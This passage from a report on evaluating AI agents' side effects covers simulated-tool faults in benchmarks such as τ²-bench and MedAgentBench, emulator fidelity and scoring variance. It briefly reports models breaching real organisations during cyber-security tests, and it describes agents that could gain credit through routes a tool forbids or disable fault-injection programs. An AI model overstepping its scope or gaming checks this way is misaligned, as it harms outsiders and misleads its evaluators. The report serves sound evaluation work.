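Repeating a test enough times to get a reliable result can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario. With 50 scenarios and a complex agent that costs $5–15 per run, one round of testing would cost $25,000–75,000. Simple tasks cost far less, and AgentAssay's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents per run.

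Rare mistakes take even more runs to detect. If an agent deletes the wrong volume once in every thousand tasks, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will not include the mistake. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $5–15 per run, testing for this one effect would cost $15,000–45,000. Giving the agent a strong reason to make the mistake reduces the number of runs needed, but the measured error rate then no longer describes ordinary work.

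Checking the system's state also takes work. Bandi and colleagues observe that benchmarks with purpose-built verification scripts have stayed below 250 tasks because people have to write both the tasks and the checks. Toolathlon, for example, has 108 tasks and MCPMark has 127. MCP-Atlas reached 1,000 tasks by scoring the agent's answers instead of checking the system's state. An unwanted change is harder to check for than the intended one because it could be anywhere in the system.

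Some systems are also harder to copy than others. A tester can run a database on a laptop and rebuild it in minutes, which helps explain why databases have the strongest evidence in the table. A faithful copy of a cloud provider would need its permission rules, backups and billing. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues avoided this problem by using Azure itself. For chat, they used a private RocketChat server, with language models playing the agent's colleagues. A model can give a plausible reply to one message, but simulating what thousands of customers would do after receiving a wrong message would be much harder.

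Some damage, such as an unexpected cloud bill, may appear only months after the test. A tester who runs a private copy of a message broker can shorten the wait by changing its clock, but can't change a cloud provider's clock.

Testing on live systems requires no copy of them, but the agent may cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber-security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

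Testing real effects is much safer in a separate cloud account with no customer data, a spending limit and no route to other accounts. The tester can create expendable volumes and logs there for an agent to delete or turn off. Effects that depend on outsiders are harder to test this way, since a test of whether an agent would email every customer can't send email to real customers. To test such effects, the tester has to simulate either the tool or the outsiders.

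## Whether simulated tools do what they report

A simulated tool is a program written for the test, and it can have faults. It might return the message "volume deleted" but leave the volume in place, so the agent never has to deal with the loss. Or it might delete a volume that the real provider would have protected, which lets the agent do damage in the test that it couldn't do in production. Both calls count toward tool coverage, but neither gives the tester reliable evidence about deletion.

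### Turning a description into a contract

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) looked for such faults in 34 state-changing tools from AgentDojo and three other published benchmarks. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records, τ²-bench is the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, and MM-ToolSandbox tests agents that work with images as well as text.

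For each tool, a person or a language model reads the description the agent sees and writes a contract, a list of conditions that a program can test. The conditions cover what must be true before the call, what the call should change, what it should leave alone, which arguments should affect the result, and how the tool signals success. Any condition based on published wording includes a quotation of it, which a program checks for accuracy.

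The audit of `refuel_data`, a τ²-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line, worked like this:

1. The tool's description includes the requirement "Line status must be Active".
2. The contract turns this into a condition on the line's stored status. If the line isn't active, the tool should return an error and change nothing.
3. The checker builds a fresh copy of the simulated phone company, records its whole state, and looks for a line that breaks the condition. It finds a suspended one.
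4. It calls the tool to add 40 GB to that line.
5. It records the state again and compares the two copies. The line has gained 40 GB, there is a new draft bill for $80, and the tool has returned a success message.

The tool had therefore broken its contract. The code does contain a check of the line's status, but somebody had disabled it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues sort such faults into six classes:

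| Class | What goes wrong | Example in a published benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool signals success without making the change | MedAgentBench's write tool |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts when it should refuse | τ²-bench's `refuel_data` |
| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter makes no difference | AgentDojo's car-rental tool doesn't store the end time |
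| Partial effect | The tool makes only some of the changes | τ²-bench's flight cancellation doesn't free the seats |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls lead to a state that should be impossible | None found |
| Reset leak | A reset doesn't restore the starting state | None found |

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a related reset fault in an existing benchmark. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database to work out the correct result, but never restores the state the agent left. The score is correct, but a tester who later checked the database for unwanted deletions would be examining the wrong data.

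Bellibatlu and colleagues don't count a simplification as a fault if the agent can read about it. The cancellation tool in τ²-bench doesn't free the seats and records this in a log that agents never see, so this omission counts as a fault. This rule is fair to the agent, but it doesn't ensure that a test is informative. A deletion tool whose description warned that it deletes nothing would pass the audit, although a test that used it would provide no information about deletion.

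### A medical record that never changes

MedAgentBench sends an agent's requests to read a patient's record to a simulated records system, but it doesn't send write requests there. It checks only that a write request has a valid format, then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing the record. The MedAgentBench paper explains this design, but the agent's instructions don't mention it.

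The grader relies on the same message. In all 150 tasks that require a write, it judges the write from the transcript and never reads the record back. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, measure whether the agent composed the right request. This is level 3 evidence on this report's six-level scale, because the agent passes consequential arguments to a dummy tool.

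The design could also disadvantage a careful agent. Checking the record after a change would be good practice in a real hospital, but here the agent finds the old values and may reasonably send the request again.

### A refuelled line and the scores that depend on it

The faulty `refuel_data` tool could affect many scores, because 1,135 of τ²-bench's 2,285 telecom tasks check data that the tool can wrongly change. But Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any published score is wrong. The reference solutions to 1,120 tasks call the tool, but never on an inactive line.

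To test how the scorer would treat the fault, they altered all 1,120 solutions so that each one suspended the line, refuelled it and then reactivated it. The scorer gave every run full marks with the original tool, but every run failed with a repaired tool that refused to refuel a suspended line. With the original tool, an agent that took this route would earn credit for a change the tool's description forbids. Nobody has measured how often agents do this.

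A cloud simulator could have the same fault. If it let an agent delete a database while deletion protection was still on, a benchmark that rewarded lower costs might give credit for a deletion that AWS would have blocked.

### What the audit found and missed

The audit confirmed seven faults in tools and one in an evaluator, MedAgentBench's grader. These numbers don't give a fault rate across the four benchmarks, because Bellibatlu and colleagues included some tools they already knew were faulty.

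AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which they went on to audit every mutating tool. At least 5 of the 25 behave differently from their descriptions. One can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't make it stop recurring. Another, which invites a person to Slack, takes their email address but never uses it. A third marks a calendar event as cancelled but leaves it in the calendar's listings, although the tool's description says the event will disappear. The security tests by He et al. covered nearly all of AgentDojo's action tools, so they probably included calls to some of these.

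"At least" is important, because the checker misses most faults. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 faults in working tools to measure this:

| Planted fault | Planted | Detected | Missed | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Unenforced precondition | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Ignored argument | 21 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Partial effect | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Invariant break | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

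In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the fault but no test call revealed it. Some of those planted faults may not have changed how the tool behaved. The checker also wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases that resembled faults.

People reading the code found seven of the eight confirmed faults, and a simple scan of the code found the eighth. Running the tools mostly confirmed what the researchers already suspected, though it revealed the calendar fault. A team with only a few tools that can cause severe effects should probably read the tools' code as well as run a checker.

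### Evidence closer to infrastructure

None of the four benchmarks simulates the administration of cloud accounts, Kubernetes clusters or databases. The audit therefore gives a reason to check simulated tools for those systems and a method for doing so, but it does not measure how often such tools are faulty. No comparable audit of the simulated tools in an infrastructure benchmark appears to exist.

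The nearest equivalent is a study of cloud emulators, programs that imitate a provider's services on a developer's own machine. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues sent the same requests to the emulators Azurite and LocalStack and to the real Azure and AWS services, then compared the replies and the stored data. Of 255 operations in five services, 94 (37%) behaved differently on the emulator in at least one test. For example, Azurite created a file from a request that Azure rejected as malformed, and LocalStack rejected a request that AWS accepted.

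These differences changed test results in five of the ten software projects that Mazhar and colleagues examined. In one project, they affected 78% of the tests that used cloud services. The study covers five services that store files, messages and database records, so it doesn't measure how well emulators imitate permission systems. It also leaves out speed and recovery from failures.

At least one benchmark depends on such an emulator. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a new version of IaC-Eval, a test of AI-written infrastructure code, that replaces AWS entirely with LocalStack. This makes the test cheaper to repeat, but code that passes may still fail on AWS. LocalStack also covers only about 11% of the operations in AWS's network firewall service, according to Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026).

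SREGym and similar benchmarks use a live cluster instead of simulated tools, so a deleted pod really disappears. The fault the agent has to repair may still be artificial. Clark and colleagues criticise benchmarks that use a separate program to create symptoms such as dropped network packets, because the only possible repair is to stop that program. In two older benchmarks, the program runs as a pod that the agent can find and disable.

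Before using each of the 20 Kubernetes tasks in *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) check that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. These checks would expose many tools that report changes they don't make, because a correct repair can't pass if the tool that makes it changes nothing. They also compared 12 other operations benchmarks and didn't credit any of them with both checks.

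Incident-Arena also scores repairs more strictly than most benchmarks. After the agent finishes, the test software keeps sending traffic and either restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. It then checks that protected data is intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. An agent that clears a backlog by deleting the waiting messages fails, even if the service looks healthy. The best agent passed 64.3% of its attempts.

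Faults in the tasks can also distort scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audits Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, for problems such as too little memory or storage to run a correct solution. It reports defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the agents' ranking.

### Scores that change from run to run

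Even when the tools work, the scoring may be unreliable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use MCP tools, 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 55 to 73 of the 95 tasks (57.9% to 76.8%). A team that compared two agents with one run each could easily mistake this variation for a difference in skill.

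The agent acted differently from run to run, and a language model wrote new scoring criteria for every task for each run. Both contributed to the range, but the experiment can't separate their effects because each run changed both.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also had experts review 496 results from four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%), including 12 of 89 from MCP-Atlas. In one τ²-bench task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the request to a human without processing either return. The agent still passed because the task's expected result was an unchanged database.

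The Tool-Veritas benchmark first checks the state of the test system. A language model then judges only matters such as how clearly the agent communicated, and it can't overturn a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and the benchmark was stricter in the other 19. Its comparison with the benchmarks it outperformed isn't controlled, because it uses different tasks and models.

Simulated tools still need to be accurate when a scorer checks the state first. τ²-bench's telecom scorer reads the stored data, and it rewarded refuelling data on suspended lines because the tool had stored a change it should have refused.

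### What an infrastructure simulator has to reproduce

Five properties of real infrastructure affect whether a test result is likely to hold in production. The list is this report's own, based on the incidents and experiments described so far.

| Property | What the simulator needs to copy | What a test may get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which requests each credential allows, including requests its owner didn't expect | The simulator refuses a found token that would work in production, so the agent looks harmless |
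| Delays | Slow replies, request limits and changes that finish later | The agent never faces the uncertainty that leads it to repeat a request |
| Shared resources | Other programs and people using the same systems | Deleting a shared network breaks nothing in the test |
| Backups | Which copies survive a deletion, and for how long | A permanent loss looks recoverable, or the reverse |
| Partial failure | Operations that stop halfway, or succeed but return an error | Nobody learns how the agent handles a half-finished change |

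Small details of how tools check permissions can be hard to simulate. *SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model to simulate tools, and its replies matched those of real test tools in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the caller's identity before or after it examines the arguments. That order can determine what an agent without permission learns from an error message.

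Common emulators often leave out delays. According to *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), moto, a widely used AWS emulator, doesn't model response times or request limits. Li's agents produced most of their duplicates when a request was slow or arrived twice, so a simulator that always responds promptly could make the same agents look much safer.

A simulator without unrelated activity also makes diagnosis too easy. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the failure, even when it was an unrelated disturbance. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit their diagnosis.

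For backups, the simulator has to imitate a particular product, since database engines differ in what they can undo.

Partial failures can reveal weaknesses that a complete failure would not. In one SREGym problem, a disk occasionally returns read errors. In every run that Clark and colleagues examined, the agents blamed the application, and none suggested checking the disk. In production, that mistake could lead an agent to change working software while the disk kept failing.

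A team can test a simulator by comparing it with recordings of the real service. *ClawsBench* (2026) does this for its simulated office software and logs 65 surprising behaviours in the real services. Its simulated Slack covers 45 of 83 operations. Recordings are least likely to include severe effects, because someone has to cause the effect in the real service to record it, for example by deleting a real storage volume.

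A simulator doesn't have to be fully accurate if the team knows where it differs from the real service. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that runs software tests on an emulator, except for tests that use an operation known to behave differently there, which it runs on the real service. A team testing an agent could similarly use an emulator for routine tasks and a separate cloud account for deletions and permission changes.
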